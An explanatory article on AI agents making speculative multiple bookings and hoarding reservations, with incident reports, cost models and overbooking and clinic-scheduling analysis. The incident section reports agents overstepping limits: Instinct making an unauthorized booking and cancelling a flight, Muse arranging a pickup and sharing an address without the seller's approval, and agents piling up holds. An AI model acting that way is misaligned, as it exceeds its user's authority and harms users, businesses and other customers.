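# Speculative multiple bookings and reservation hoarding by AI agents

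## What is a speculative booking, and how does an AI agent come to make one?

A speculative booking is a reservation that someone makes before deciding whether to use it. People made them long before AI. A couple who cannot agree on dinner might book two restaurants and cancel one, or a traveller who has not settled on a route might reserve rooms in two towns. Many restaurants charge nothing for a reservation, so the main limit on the habit was probably the effort of making another phone call or spending another few minutes on a website, and then remembering to cancel.

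AI agents do most of that work. An AI agent here means a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person (its user), such as sending emails, filling in web forms and making phone calls. Two of the best known are Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts by late October 2026 (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026), though an earlier count, from the weeks after its September launch, found that only about 3 million people prompted it in a given week (The Information, *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*). Dots became available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026 (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*), and that plan costs $20 a month (Bonifacic, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, 2026).

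For example, a user might ask an agent on Tuesday to arrange dinner for two on Friday. The agent books a table for half past seven at each of three restaurants. This keeps all three options open until Friday afternoon, when the user picks one and the agent cancels the other two, without the user paying anything for the extra bookings.

Each of those reservations is a *hold*, meaning any act that keeps a place or an item from other customers for a time. A doctor's appointment is also a hold, as is an online shopping cart that reserves its contents for a few minutes. All three of the Friday holds were speculative, including the one the couple used, because on Tuesday the agent had not decided to use any particular table. Two of them were also surplus, since the couple needed only one table.

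*Reservation hoarding* means keeping more holds than one can use while other people want them, whatever the motive and whether or not it was planned. If all three restaurants had spare tables on Friday anyway, the agent made speculative bookings but did not hoard. If one of them turned someone away on Wednesday because the agent was holding a table that the couple never used, that person is a *displaced customer*.

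If the agent had forgotten to cancel, the restaurants would have had two *no-shows*, bookings that the customer neither uses nor cancels. Some businesses expect no-shows and protect themselves by *overbooking*, which means accepting more bookings than they have places. The agent did cancel, but this may have been a *late release*, a cancellation made when the business may no longer be able to fill the place. The cutoff varies with the *refill chance*, the probability that somebody else takes the released place before it expires. At four o'clock on a Friday, that chance may be excellent for a famous restaurant with a waiting list and poor for a quiet one in the suburbs.

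### Forms of speculative booking

The Friday dinner is an example of several bookings for one need, probably the most familiar form of speculative booking. At most one of the bookings can be used.

A single hold can do similar damage if somebody keeps renewing it. Some shops reserve an item for a short time once a customer puts it in a cart, so that nobody else can buy it during checkout. A customer who puts the item back in the cart each time the timer runs out can keep it off the market without paying. *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) describes how a journalist got Muse to do this at The RealReal, a second-hand luxury shop that holds items in carts for 20 minutes.

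People also book before they know whether they will need the reservation. Popular restaurants encourage this by releasing tables far in advance. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, described trying to book a table at Julius' Castle in San Francisco when reservations opened and finding the whole month gone within about 90 seconds. Diners at such places have to book before they know their plans, so it is tempting to take a Saturday first and check the calendar afterwards. An agent could do the same without being asked. OpenAI advertises Dots as finding ways to help "before you ask", and such an assistant might notice an anniversary in the user's calendar and book a table in case the couple want to go out.

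Some people also book speculatively to resell. They don't intend to use the reservation themselves and hope somebody else will pay for it. A seller might book four Saturday tables at a fashionable restaurant, find buyers for three and cancel the last one on Saturday morning. New York introduced rules in 2024 for services that use bots to book sought-after tables, according to Jackson (2026) in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*.

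Complaints about speculative bookings often bring up two separate practices. One is watching, where an agent checks a booking page day and night and takes a table when one appears. The other is speed, where an agent completes the form in a second or two, before a person has finished typing a name. In both cases the agent takes one place, and its user means to occupy it. This may well be unfair to people without agents, but it only changes who gets the table, whereas a speculative booking can leave the table empty.

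Fast booking and hoarding are easy to confuse from the outside. Barmann reasonably doubted that human typing alone could have taken every reservation at Julius' Castle in 90 seconds. But a few hundred agents, each booking one table for a couple who planned to eat there, would fill the restaurant as quickly as a handful of agents hoarding all the tables. To tell the two apart, one would need to know how many of the bookings were later cancelled or never used.

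### How agents book

What an agent can hold, and whether it can let go again, depends a good deal on how it reaches the business.

The simplest arrangement is a partner connection, where a reservation platform gives an AI company direct access to its booking system. Resy, an American restaurant platform, has one with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The user asks for, say, sushi for four tonight, and ChatGPT lists restaurants with their open times. The user picks a time, enters contact details and confirms without leaving the chat. Anthropic's *Resy* offers much the same inside the chatbot Claude.

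ChatGPT also books through the platforms OpenTable and Yelp. *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you* (Komando, 2026) explains that the chat can make a reservation but cannot change or cancel one, so the user has to do that on the platform. If the three Friday tables were booked this way, the user would have to cancel two of them by hand. A user who assumed that ChatGPT would do it would leave two restaurants with no-shows, and might get a fee or a strike on the account.

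Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of its search engine, looks for open tables across several booking platforms and then gives the user a link to complete the booking, as Madikane described in *Booking restaurants in South Africa has just got easier* (2026). A person still has to make each booking, which somewhat limits speculative ones.

An agent can also use a web browser to open the restaurant's booking page, sign in, choose a time and press the button, as a person would. Muse gives every user a separate cloud computer with its own browser, according to eesel AI's *What is Meta Muse?*. Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, as Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026). This method needs no agreement with the business, and some businesses object to that. Amazon blocked Muse within weeks of Muse's launch. An Amazon spokesperson argued that applications that buy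 for customers should respect a business's decision about whether to take part, according to Gil's *Amazon Brings Down the Hammer on Meta’s Muse AI Agent* (2026).

A browser matters for surplus holds mainly because it lets an agent book on many different sites. The agent can take one table on Resy, another on OpenTable and a third on a restaurant's own website. Resy could in principle notice two overlapping reservations under one phone number on its own system, but it would have no obvious way to find out about the other two tables. However, a browser agent can also go back and cancel on any site that has a cancel button.

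The remaining method is the telephone. Google runs a service in most US states that takes a customer's preferred time and party size, then has an automated voice call the business to make the appointment. Google limits repeat calls for the same information, and a business can opt out by telling the caller to stop. Google's listed reasons for calling include new bookings, waiting times and prices, but not cancellations. Muse can also make calls. According to Kowalski's *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch* (2026), Meta's help page allows up to 20 a day. That is slow by software standards, and each call occupies a member of staff, but 20 calls are enough to hold a Friday table at every good restaurant in a small town. British restaurants began reporting trouble with automated requests around the time Muse launched in the UK, according to Business Quarter's *AI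 agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026), although Kowalski cautioned that nobody had confirmed Muse as the caller.

### How surplus holds arise

Sometimes the user asks for speculative bookings, with an instruction such as "Book three places and we'll decide on Friday." The agent then has clear *authority*, the power a user gives an agent to bind the user to others, and it was the user who chose to over-book. According to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026), the journalist who tested The RealReal's carts gave this kind of instruction for ten listings she did not intend to buy.

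A looser instruction can have the same result without anyone intending it. Suppose the user types "get me a table on Friday, whatever it takes". A single reservation might fall through because the restaurant loses it or the user decides against Italian food. A second reservation makes success more likely, costs the user nothing and falls well within "whatever it takes". The instruction doesn't mention other diners, so an agent that follows it literally has a reason to keep adding holds unless its training or its developer's rules give it a reason to stop.

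Whether the user can catch this when the agent asks for approval depends on the settings. According to documentation from Bland, a company whose add-on gives Muse a phone line, permissions in Muse can persist for a task, a site or future actions, so a user who approves the first booking may never be asked about the second. If approval is required only for payments, the agent can also reserve a table without asking when the booking carries no charge.

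A technical fault can also lead an agent to make an extra booking. Suppose an agent submits a booking form and the restaurant's system records the reservation, but the confirmation page fails to load. The agent sees an error and submits the form again, or gives up and books somewhere else. The user now has two tables, but neither the user nor the agent knows about the first, so nobody will cancel it. The standard remedy is to give each request a unique number, so that the receiving system can ignore a repeat of one it has already processed. This works when both systems support it, as they can in a partner connection. When an agent clicks through a web page, the result depends on how the page handles a second click. This scenario is inferred from how booking forms work and is not a reported case. But Barmann got an error on every attempt at Julius' Castle, and an agent would retry in that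 kind of situation.

Finally, several agents may work for one household. One partner asks Muse for a table on Friday, the other asks a dot, and each agent books a restaurant without access to the other's reservations. A shared agent would avoid the double booking, but only if the whole household used it. Laguilles reported in *Zest launches AI restaurant concierge for group chats* (2026) that Zest, a restaurant concierge that works by text message, can join a group chat and book for everyone in it.

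The faulty retry and the two-agent household don't fit the definition of a speculative booking very well, because somebody firmly intended to use each table at the time of booking. They can still amount to hoarding, and a person the restaurant turns away can't tell them from speculative bookings.

### Why software changes the scale

People made speculative bookings before AI agents existed, but an agent reduces the effort of placing each additional hold. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much that matters.

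Suppose that each restaurant has a probability *p* of still suiting the user on Friday, independently of the others. If the user already has *n* holds, another helps only if all *n* turn out to be unsuitable and the new one is suitable. It therefore adds *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ to the chance that at least one suits. With *p* at 0.6, the first hold adds 60 percentage points, the second adds 24 and the third just under 10. The gain shrinks fast but never reaches zero, so the number of holds worth making depends on how much time, effort or money each one takes.

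Suppose a suitable table is worth $30 to the user. If booking and cancelling a table is $4 worth of trouble, the user will stop at two holds, because the third adds only $2.88 of benefit. If an agent cuts that trouble to five cents, the same user, with the same tastes, will go on to seven. This calculation ignores the effect on people who wanted the other six tables. The numbers are invented and assume there is no cancellation fee.

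Agents save even more effort when renewing timed holds. If a cart holds an item for 20 minutes, keeping it there for eight hours takes 23 renewals after the first hold. Hardly anyone would do this by hand for a handbag they might not buy, but an agent can do it from a single instruction.

The number of users also matters. If, in a given week, 1% of 10 million Muse accounts did what the Friday agent did, they would produce 200,000 surplus holds. Nobody has published the real share, and it could be far lower.

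Cancelling a booking takes an agent as little effort as holding one. If the user had decided on Wednesday, an agent able to cancel could have released the two spare tables within a minute, whereas a busy person might have put it off until Friday.

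## What have AI agents been seen to do?

Much of the public evidence on how AI agents handle reservations comes from journalists and restaurant owners. It includes one clear demonstration that an agent can keep goods from other shoppers for hours. There are also many stories about restaurant tables, but most describe fast booking, repeated checking or mistakes rather than hoarding.

### The RealReal test

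The Verge, a technology news site, published the demonstration on 22 October 2026. Its reporter Mia Sato picked a brand on The RealReal and told Muse to put the ten newest listings in a cart and add them again whenever their 20-minute holds ran out. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* describes a series of holds that lasted much of the day, with brief gaps between them. Sato bought none of the items, and the holds ended because she stopped the test.

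EconoTimes differs on one detail, reporting that Sato repeated the request after each hold expired. In that case, eight hours of holds would have taken two dozen messages, and the agent would have saved her only some clicking. Radar Digital's version seems more likely because it is more specific about the instruction and because Yildirim also linked the result to agents' ability to work around the clock.

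The RealReal mostly sells one-of-a-kind pieces, so it has no second copy to offer while an item is in someone's cart. The company says in its rules that the 20-minute limit is meant to prevent indefinite reservations and give other people a chance to buy. But the limit applies to each hold separately, so Muse could start a new hold.

Other shoppers' chances of finding an item available depended on how long the gaps lasted, which the published accounts don't include. If each gap lasted one minute, each item would have been on sale for one minute in every 21. A shopper who looked once, at a random moment, would have had about a 5% chance of finding it available, and one who looked five times during the day would have had about a 22% chance. Another agent reloading the page every few seconds would almost certainly have caught the first gap. This kind of holding therefore probably harms people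 who shop by hand the most.

Muse acted on a deliberate instruction from Sato and used a cart feature that is open to every customer. Radar Digital also pointed out that the test did not show that anyone gave up on a purchase or lost money. This matters because holding items is hoarding only if other people want them. Other shoppers probably wanted the newest listings from a sought-after brand, but the test did not identify any.

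Sato's test showed that one popular consumer agent will spend hours carrying out an explicit order to hold items, but the test included nothing to compare this with. It is much weaker evidence about what agents do when nobody tells them to hold things. To find that out, a tester would need to give a looser instruction, such as "make sure I get one of these bags", leave the number of holds to the agent, and count them. It would also help to test several agents and see whether they hold fewer items when the instruction mentions that other people want them.

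At first, The RealReal's chief technology officer, Luke Friang, told The Verge that the company would continue to let outside agents browse, use accounts and interact with the marketplace, and that it had protections against automated activity that could harm customers' experience. But within a week, on 27 October, Yildirim reported that the company was strengthening its defences against bots and would make it harder for shopping agents to log in, add items to a cart and check out. These obstacles presumably also affect agents whose users intend to buy.

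Meta replied that users can step in while Muse is working and that it designed Muse to ask for permission before a purchase. Neither safeguard would have helped the other shoppers, because Sato wanted the holds and had no reason to step in, and there was no purchase to approve.

The same instruction might fail elsewhere. In The Verge's tests at Target, an American retailer, Muse could open some pages but at other times ran into automated blocks.

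### Bookings that users did not authorize

The Atlantic reported in September 2026 that a user of Instinct, another AI assistant, faced a $200 no-show fee for a restaurant booking the user says they never authorized. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) reports that Instinct has also cancelled flights and got users banned from platforms.

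If the user's account is right, the $200 table was a mistake by the agent. Nothing suggests that Instinct was holding several tables for one dinner, so the case is not evidence of hoarding, but it shows that an agent's mistake can leave a restaurant with a no-show.

A restaurant that charges for no-shows may not take any payment at the time of booking. If an agent asks for approval only before payments, its user might not learn of the booking until the no-show fee is charged. It is unclear whether Instinct's settings worked that way in this case.

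Someone who lets an agent hold three tables relies on it to cancel the right two. Direct Message News reported that, in one case, Instinct cancelled a flight in the middle of a user's query. An agent that made a similar mistake with the three Friday tables might cancel the one the couple had chosen and keep the two spares.

Muse made a different sort of unauthorized appointment in late September 2026. Matt Robb of Toronto was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's site for second-hand sales. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* explains that a standing message setting let Muse arrange a pickup at Robb's building without his knowledge. Robb had expected to give another approval before any visit. Muse's reply had suggested he was home, but he was away when the buyer arrived. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.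 *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address* (Kinchlow, 2026) describes what appears to be the same sale and reports that Muse also shared the seller's pickup address.

This was a single appointment, so it was not hoarding either, but the buyer made a wasted trip because of a commitment Robb knew nothing about. Robb had allowed Muse to answer messages, and answering messages about a sale can easily lead to agreeing on a time and place.

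### Suspended accounts and vanishing tables

Business Insider and CNN reported in September 2026 that Resy had suspended an investor's account after an agent constantly tried to book tables. This is a case of repeated checking, which doesn't take a table from other diners unless the agent books one. The suspension is evidence that Resy objected to the attempts, but it doesn't show how many tables the agent booked, if any.

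*AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) describes automated booking on a much larger scale on Resy. Agents refreshed pages thousands of times and took every available reservation, and Resy responded by banning bots. The problem was worst in New York, where a hard-to-get table is a status symbol. Sources at Resy said several banned accounts had used bots to book 4 Charles Prime Rib. The ban can't cover all AI bookings, since Resy itself takes reservations through ChatGPT.

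Faisal's description fits repeated checking followed by fast booking. It may also fit hoarding, if a few people were taking far more tables than they could use. Some of the bots may have belonged to resellers. Faisal doesn't say where the account comes from, so it is hard to judge how much of it concerns the new consumer agents.

It is equally unclear whether hoarding explains why tables disappear in seconds on OpenTable. Barmann, who had failed to get a table at Julius' Castle, found similar complaints about a one-night pizza event at A16, another San Francisco restaurant. One customer said they had a table for two in the checkout, but everything was gone within two seconds.

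The investor and the Instinct user both faced consequences for what their agents did. One had an account suspended, and the other was charged a $200 fee. Careless or excessive booking can therefore harm the user even if the bookings themselves are free.

### What restaurants report

Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York, made the most direct claim about cancellations. In November 2026, she told the food news site Grub Street that AI bookings have "the highest likelihood of cancellation" and are the most prone to errors, as Barmann reported. One such error is booking a table for five for a party of two.

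We would expect a high cancellation rate if agents were making several bookings for one dinner, but it could also have more ordinary causes. An agent that books the wrong size of table will often have to cancel and rebook. Agents also make it easy to book well in advance, and plans made a month ahead are more likely to change than plans made that morning.

It is also unclear how the restaurant knows which bookings come from AI. The platform can probably identify a reservation made through ChatGPT, and staff may recognise an automated voice on the phone. An agent that fills in the ordinary web form is much harder to distinguish from a person. If staff mostly recognise the clumsy agents, AI bookings as a whole will seem worse than they are.

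The booking for five was an error, but its effect is similar to hoarding. Two people eat, three chairs stay empty, and a group of five that wanted the same time may have gone elsewhere. This can happen with a single reservation, and it would not appear in a count of cancellations and no-shows because the two diners turn up.

AI can also help customers after they cancel. Barmann described restaurants that tried to charge cancellation fees and received lawyerly emails, several pages long, that questioned whether the fees were legal and demanded refunds. Ashwin Deshmukh, co-owner of the Manhattan bistro Jean's, complained of AI emails that play on the staff's sympathy, such as a request to switch a table for six because somebody is dying. Neither story shows an agent making surplus bookings. However, cancellation fees are one of the few things that make surplus bookings expensive, and they are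 less of a deterrent if customers can contest them with one prompt.

British restaurants described milder trouble. The Guardian covered their complaints on 28 November 2026, the week Muse launched in the UK, and Faisal wrote about them the next day. Dave Strauss co-owns Bouchon Racine, a French restaurant that had recently been named UK restaurant of the year, and answers its phone every day from 11am. Strauss took a call from a very realistic voice that seemed slightly off, and when asked whether it was a bot, the voice confirmed that it was "an AI booking process". Strauss argued with it and told it never to call again, but found this unsatisfying because it didn't argue back.

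A single call to request a table is ordinary booking, even when the caller is automated. It takes up staff time, as any call does, and Strauss seems to have objected mainly to the automation. Kowalski cautioned that the caller may not have been Muse. Business Quarter described the wider problem as a new intermediary between restaurants and their customers.

Kimberley Coke, a concierge who gets tables at top restaurants for celebrities, was more worried about no-shows. Coke argued that restaurants have no idea who is coming when people book through an app, and that empty tables are especially damaging in December. The concern is reasonable, but Coke did not report a particular no-show by an agent's user. Coke also books by phone and WhatsApp for a living, so AI agents are competitors.

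Some owners are already changing how they take reservations. Jeremy King, who owns Simpson's in the Strand, Arlington and the Park, said that diners would find it much easier to get a prime table there by phoning. Strauss would like to get rid of online booking altogether. Taking bookings by phone may not keep agents out for long, though, since the bot that annoyed Strauss used the phone.

None of these British accounts describes an agent holding two tables for the same dinner.

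### What remains unmeasured

Nobody appears to have published an industry-wide cancellation rate for bookings by AI agents. Signorelli's remark is a comparison by one restaurateur, without figures.

Even a reliable cancellation rate would be hard to interpret, because surplus bookings and ordinary changes of plan can produce the same rate. In a group of 100 people who use agents to book dinner, 90 might book one table each, while the other ten book three each and later cancel two. Together they would make 120 bookings and cancel 20, or one in six. The rate would be the same if 120 people booked one table each and 20 of them cancelled because they fell ill or changed their plans.

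Telling these groups apart requires linking the bookings that each person made for the same evening. A reservation platform can do this only for its own restaurants. The companies that run the agents are better placed, because they should be able to see from their records how often one request led to two or more reservations and how long the agent kept the spares. Meta has committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme for Muse with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, but it is unclear whether the scheme will cover reservations.

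Businesses also need to know which customers are agents. Meta has arranged for Muse to connect directly to several British companies, including Marks & Spencer and easyJet, which should make the agent's orders easier to identify. At other companies, Muse uses the ordinary website, and the company may have to guess whether a customer is an agent.

Displaced customers are harder to count than cancellations. Someone who finds no table on a booking page will often close it, and the restaurant may never learn that they wanted to come. An online shop may have better records. The RealReal, for example, could probably work out how many people opened those ten listings while Muse was holding them, and whether any came back to buy.

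## Who bears the cost of unused holds, and does cancelling early remove it?

Muse kept ten items off sale at The RealReal for much of a day, but the shop could still sell all ten once the test ended. A restaurant can't sell a Friday evening table once the evening is over, and a dentist can't fill a ten o'clock appointment after that time has passed. Specialists in airline and hotel pricing call this kind of loss "spoilage", according to UC Davis' *Professors Offer Model for Airline, Hotel Industries*.

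By then the restaurant has also spent money on the evening. Jason Cichonski, who owns the 24-seat Messina Social Club in Philadelphia, explained in Fine Dining Lovers' *The Golden Age of Dining Has a Commitment Problem* that restaurants schedule cooks and servers and order food based on how many guests they expect. Messina mostly serves tasting menus. If the kitchen takes out an ingredient for guests who don't come, it can't sell that ingredient to anyone else.

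The restaurant's lost sales are less obvious. *Restaurant No-Shows in 2026* (2026), by Bloom Intelligence, which sells marketing software to restaurants, values each no-show at about $165, the average bill for a reservation in the company's network. That may be fair for a couple who would have eaten there but forgot. But a couple holding tables at three restaurants were only ever going to eat at one, so the other two lose a sale only if somebody else wanted the table. On a quiet Monday, when no other diner is turned away, a surplus hold costs the restaurant only what it spent on getting ready.

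### Sixty tables on a Friday

Suppose the restaurants in a small town have 60 tables between them on Friday evening, and more than 60 parties want one. If no party books more than one table and everyone with a booking turns up, 60 parties eat out.

Now suppose every party has an agent that holds three tables and later cancels two. The first 20 parties to book hold all 60 tables, and everyone who tries after them finds none available. On Friday those 20 parties each choose one table, and the other 40 come free.

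The refill chance determines how many of the 40 tables stay empty. If it is 0.6, other customers take 24 and 16 stay empty, so 44 parties eat out instead of 60. If it is 0.9, other customers take 36 and four stay empty.

More generally, if each party holds *k* tables and uses one, and *r* is the refill chance, the share of tables that somebody uses is

1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)*r*

The 1/*k* is for the tables that the original parties keep. The rest is for the tables they release, multiplied by the chance that each finds another customer. For 60 tables, the formula gives these numbers of tables in use:

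| Tables held per party | No refills | Refill chance 0.6 | Refill chance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 48 | 57 |
| 3 | 20 | 44 | 56 |
| 6 | 10 | 40 | 55 |

The refill chance, *r*, matters more here than the number of holds. When *r* is 0.9, doubling each party's holds from three to six leaves only one more table empty. The share of tables in use never falls below *r*, however many tables each party holds.

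This result depends on the generous assumptions that all tables are interchangeable and that the people who take the released tables book only one each and turn up. If they also hold three and release two, each round of bookings creates another round of cancellations. With a refill chance of 0.6 in every round, only about 33 of the 60 tables would end up in use, rather than 44. The later rounds would also happen closer to dinner, when it is harder to find new diners.

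The formula also keeps the refill chance fixed no matter how many tables come free at once. In practice, there may be only 30 parties still looking on Friday afternoon, enough to fill 75% of 40 released tables but only 60% of 50. If everyone moved from three holds to six, the refill chance would probably fall.

Even the four empty tables in the better case could wipe out the restaurants' profit for the evening. Bloom Intelligence puts the profit of a full-service restaurant at 3 to 5 cents per dollar of sales. At 4 cents and $165 a table, 60 occupied tables earn the town's restaurants about $400 in total. Suppose ingredients make up 30% of the bill and the kitchen saves all of them. An empty table then costs about $115, because the restaurant still pays wages and rent, and four cost about $460.

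The formula leaves out the people who tried to book between Tuesday and Friday. In both cases, the surplus holds kept 40 parties from booking. When the refill chance is 0.9, 36 parties take the released tables on Friday, but they may not be the parties that the restaurants turned away on Tuesday. Some of the parties turned away will have made other plans or failed to find a babysitter at three hours' notice. Those who do get a table have still spent three days unsure whether they would. Someone also has to handle 40 cancellations and 36 new bookings, although software now does much of this.

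Cichonski's restaurants seem to have this problem already. Between 20% and 30% of their bookings fall through on the day, and walk-in customers usually fill the empty tables. But Cichonski also hears from many people who say they couldn't get a table. These people are easy to miss if one looks only at how full the dining room is.

### How often do released places find someone?

Restaurants rarely publish their chances of refilling a cancelled table, but some owners describe them. Baby Bistro, a popular new restaurant in Los Angeles with 36 seats, takes about 75 reservations per service and, according to its co-owner Andy Schwartz, gets about as many cancellations by the time service starts. Most come before noon on the previous day, after the restaurant messages diners to confirm. On a weekend night, 100 to 300 people are waiting for a table, so somebody usually takes the place. The waiting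 list is only 30 to 75 people on weekdays, and Schwartz finds those tables harder to fill. He also doubts that the crowds will last.

A long waiting list doesn't help much if the people on it live far away. About 90% of the diners at Maude and the Bear in Staunton, Virginia, come from out of town, and Washington is nearly three hours away by car. The owner, Ian Boden, told Fine Dining Lovers that the restaurant can generally refill a table after a cancellation, but not after a no-show. A surplus hold there would need to be cancelled at least half a day before dinner for someone in Washington to use the table.

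Hospitals have better figures, because many use automated waiting lists. When an appointment comes free, the software messages several patients with later appointments, and the first to accept gets it. Woodcock, Profeta and Siegel (2026), in *Automated Waitlists for Ambulatory Appointment Scheduling*, collected results from 90 American health systems. At the median system, patients accepted 25% of the appointments the software offered. Among ten of the best performers, the median was 38.8%.

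*An Electronic Health Record–Based Automated Self-Rescheduling Tool to Improve Patient Access* (Ganeshan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar figure at the University of California, San Francisco. Between June 2022 and March 2023, the hospital's software offered 21,978 appointments, and patients took 30.5% of them.

With a refill chance of 25%, only half of the 60 places in the Friday example would end up in use. That is probably too pessimistic for a clinic, because staff can also fill appointments by hand. In all ten of the best-performing systems, they could do so even while the software's offer was open. A patient who moves forward also frees a later appointment, and the clinic has plenty of time to fill it, since patients in those systems typically moved up by 36 days.

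The people who benefit from a released appointment may not be the ones who lost out when somebody held it. Ganeshan and colleagues found that in San Francisco, patients whose main language was Chinese had 38% lower odds than English speakers of accepting an earlier appointment, after adjusting for age and other factors. Patients aged 65 or over also had somewhat lower odds than those under 40. Patients had 12 hours to log in to an online portal and accept an offer. A patient with an AI agent would easily meet such a deadline, so agents might widen these gaps.

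### No-shows and late cancellations

Restaurant no-shows are much rarer than commonly thought, at least according to two companies that sell software to restaurants. Resos, a booking system provider, counted no-shows in 2.33% of 3.77 million reservations between August 2025 and July 2026. The rate was 0.49% in Switzerland, 3.17% in the United States and 5.88% in France. Bloom Intelligence found a rate of 3.7% among 641,000 reservations at about 50 locations since January 2025.

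Both figures depend on restaurants recording no-shows. More than a quarter of the locations in the Resos data never recorded any, so the true rate is probably a little higher.

Cancellations are much more common than no-shows. In Bloom Intelligence's data, customers cancelled 15% of reservations. Resos found that 56% of cancellations came less than 24 hours before the booking or after it had started. These late cancellations outnumbered no-shows by more than three to one. But Resos did not measure how many of these tables went to other customers.

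No-show rates vary more widely in health care. In England, patients missed 8.2 million hospital outpatient appointments, or 5.4%, in 2025–26, according to NHS England's *Hospital Outpatient Activity 2025-26* (2026). They also missed 16 million appointments with family doctors in 2025, about one in 23, according to EMJ's *One in Four Miss NHS Appointments*. Rates elsewhere can be several times higher. *Global Predictors of Appointment Non-Adherence in Primary Care Settings*, a review of many studies, found rates from 5.2% to 38%, with a median of 14.2%. *Temporal trends in the non-attendance to scheduled outpatient appointments* found that patients missed 26.9% of 15.7 million appointments.

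NHS England's *Hospital Outpatient Activity 2024-25* shows that hospitals cancelled 9.2% of outpatient appointments that year, while patients cancelled 7.1% and missed 5.6%.

None of these sources has a separate count of surplus holds, but some restaurateurs suspect that diners make them. Chase Valencia, co-owner of Lasita in Los Angeles, described people who book for the same day and don't turn up, "as if they've made multiple reservations". When Valencia writes to them, some reply that they went to a different restaurant. These no-shows are most common for tables after nine o'clock, which are also the hardest to refill.

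A good agent's surplus holds would hardly affect the no-show rate. If it books three tables and always cancels two, it adds two cancellations but no no-shows. A restaurant that tracks only no-shows might therefore see no problem with agents' bookings.

In Bloom Intelligence's comparison of booking methods, customers cancelled 16.3% of online reservations but only 9.3% of phone reservations. The company attributes the gap to online booking taking less effort, which fits the earlier argument about agents. But phone bookings were also for larger groups, averaging 7.2 people against 3.3 online, and larger groups were less likely to miss a booking. Some of the gap may therefore come from the kind of dinner rather than the effort of booking it.

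### Overbooking

A business that can predict its no-shows can overbook to fill their places. If it accepts too few extra bookings, some places stay empty, and if it accepts too many, it has to turn away people who booked.

The standard rule weighs these two costs. Call the cost of an empty place Cu and the cost of refusing someone who booked Co. Suppose the business has already accepted *b* extra bookings and is considering one more. If there turn out to be more than *b* no-shows, the new booking fills a place that would have been empty and saves Cu. If there are *b* or fewer, the new booking leads to a refusal and costs Co. It is therefore worth accepting as long as

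Cu × P(more than *b* no-shows) > Co × P(at most *b* no-shows)

The business should stop once the probability of at most *b* no-shows reaches Cu/(Cu + Co).

For example, suppose a large restaurant expects 20 no-shows on a busy evening, including late cancellations it can't refill. An empty place costs it $40. Refusing someone who booked costs $120, because the restaurant has to offer compensation and may lose a regular. The ratio is 40/(40 + 120), or 0.25, so the restaurant should accept extra bookings until there is a 25% chance that the number of no-shows will be no higher than the number of extra bookings.

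How many extra bookings the restaurant should take then depends on how much the number of no-shows varies. If that number roughly follows a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, the restaurant should take about 17 extra bookings. If the standard deviation is 12, it should take about 12. It should take fewer when no-shows are harder to predict because refusing guests who have booked is expensive.

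That caution doesn't fully prevent empty places or refusals. With the smaller spread, the restaurant averages about three empty places and 0.6 refusals. With the larger spread, it averages about ten empty places and 1.8 refusals, even though it takes fewer extra bookings, and the expected cost rises from about $200 to $610.

If 200 customers each had a 10% chance of not coming and decided independently, the standard deviation of the number of no-shows would be about 4. A correlation of just 0.035 between any two customers' decisions would raise it to 12.

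Agents could easily introduce that much correlation. Suppose they all cancel at four o'clock on Friday because that is the last moment to do so for free. When people cancel at different times during the week, the restaurant can adjust the number of extra bookings as it goes. With a shared deadline, it learns of almost all the cancellations at four o'clock, when it has little time to react. If agents rely on the same reviews, they may also rank restaurants in the same order. A restaurant that is everyone's second choice could then be full all week and lose most of its bookings within a minute if the first choice is still available.

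Even without a shared deadline, heavy speculative booking makes overbooking harder. Suppose every customer holds tables at three restaurants and is equally likely to use any of them. A restaurant with ten tables would need to accept 30 bookings to expect ten parties, and it would struggle to explain to customers why it had promised each table three times. On about four evenings in ten, more than ten parties would come, and the restaurant would have to turn at least one away or make it wait.

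### Who waits in an overbooked clinic

When clinics book two patients into one slot and both come, they usually see both, but one has to wait. Which patients share a slot therefore matters a great deal.

Many clinics use machine learning to predict who is likely to miss an appointment and give those patients the overbooked slots. This makes sense if the aim is to reduce total waiting time, idle time and overtime. But *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) examines an unfair side effect, which is that if the patients with the highest predicted risk mostly belong to one racial group, that group gets a disproportionate share of the overbooked slots. Patients in those slots tend to wait longer, according to Samorani's *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*.

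Suppose a clinic books two patients at ten o'clock, each with a 50% chance of coming, and gives a third patient, with a 95% chance, a slot alone at half past ten. If one of the first two turns up, there is a 50% chance that the other does too and one of them has to wait. That patient is delayed despite coming on time, because the clinic relied on a prediction that turned out to be wrong.

Black patients can wait 30% longer than other patients, according to INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021). Samorani and colleagues found ways to schedule appointments that treat different groups equally, so overbooking doesn't have to cause this disparity.

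A similar risk could arise in England. Black patients missed about 9% of outpatient appointments in 2024–25 and White patients about 5%, based on rates published by NHS England. The figures don't show why, but differences in working hours, transport or how well hospitals communicate could all contribute. Whatever the causes, a scheduling program that learned from appointment records could give more of the overbooked slots to Black patients, including those who have never missed an appointment.

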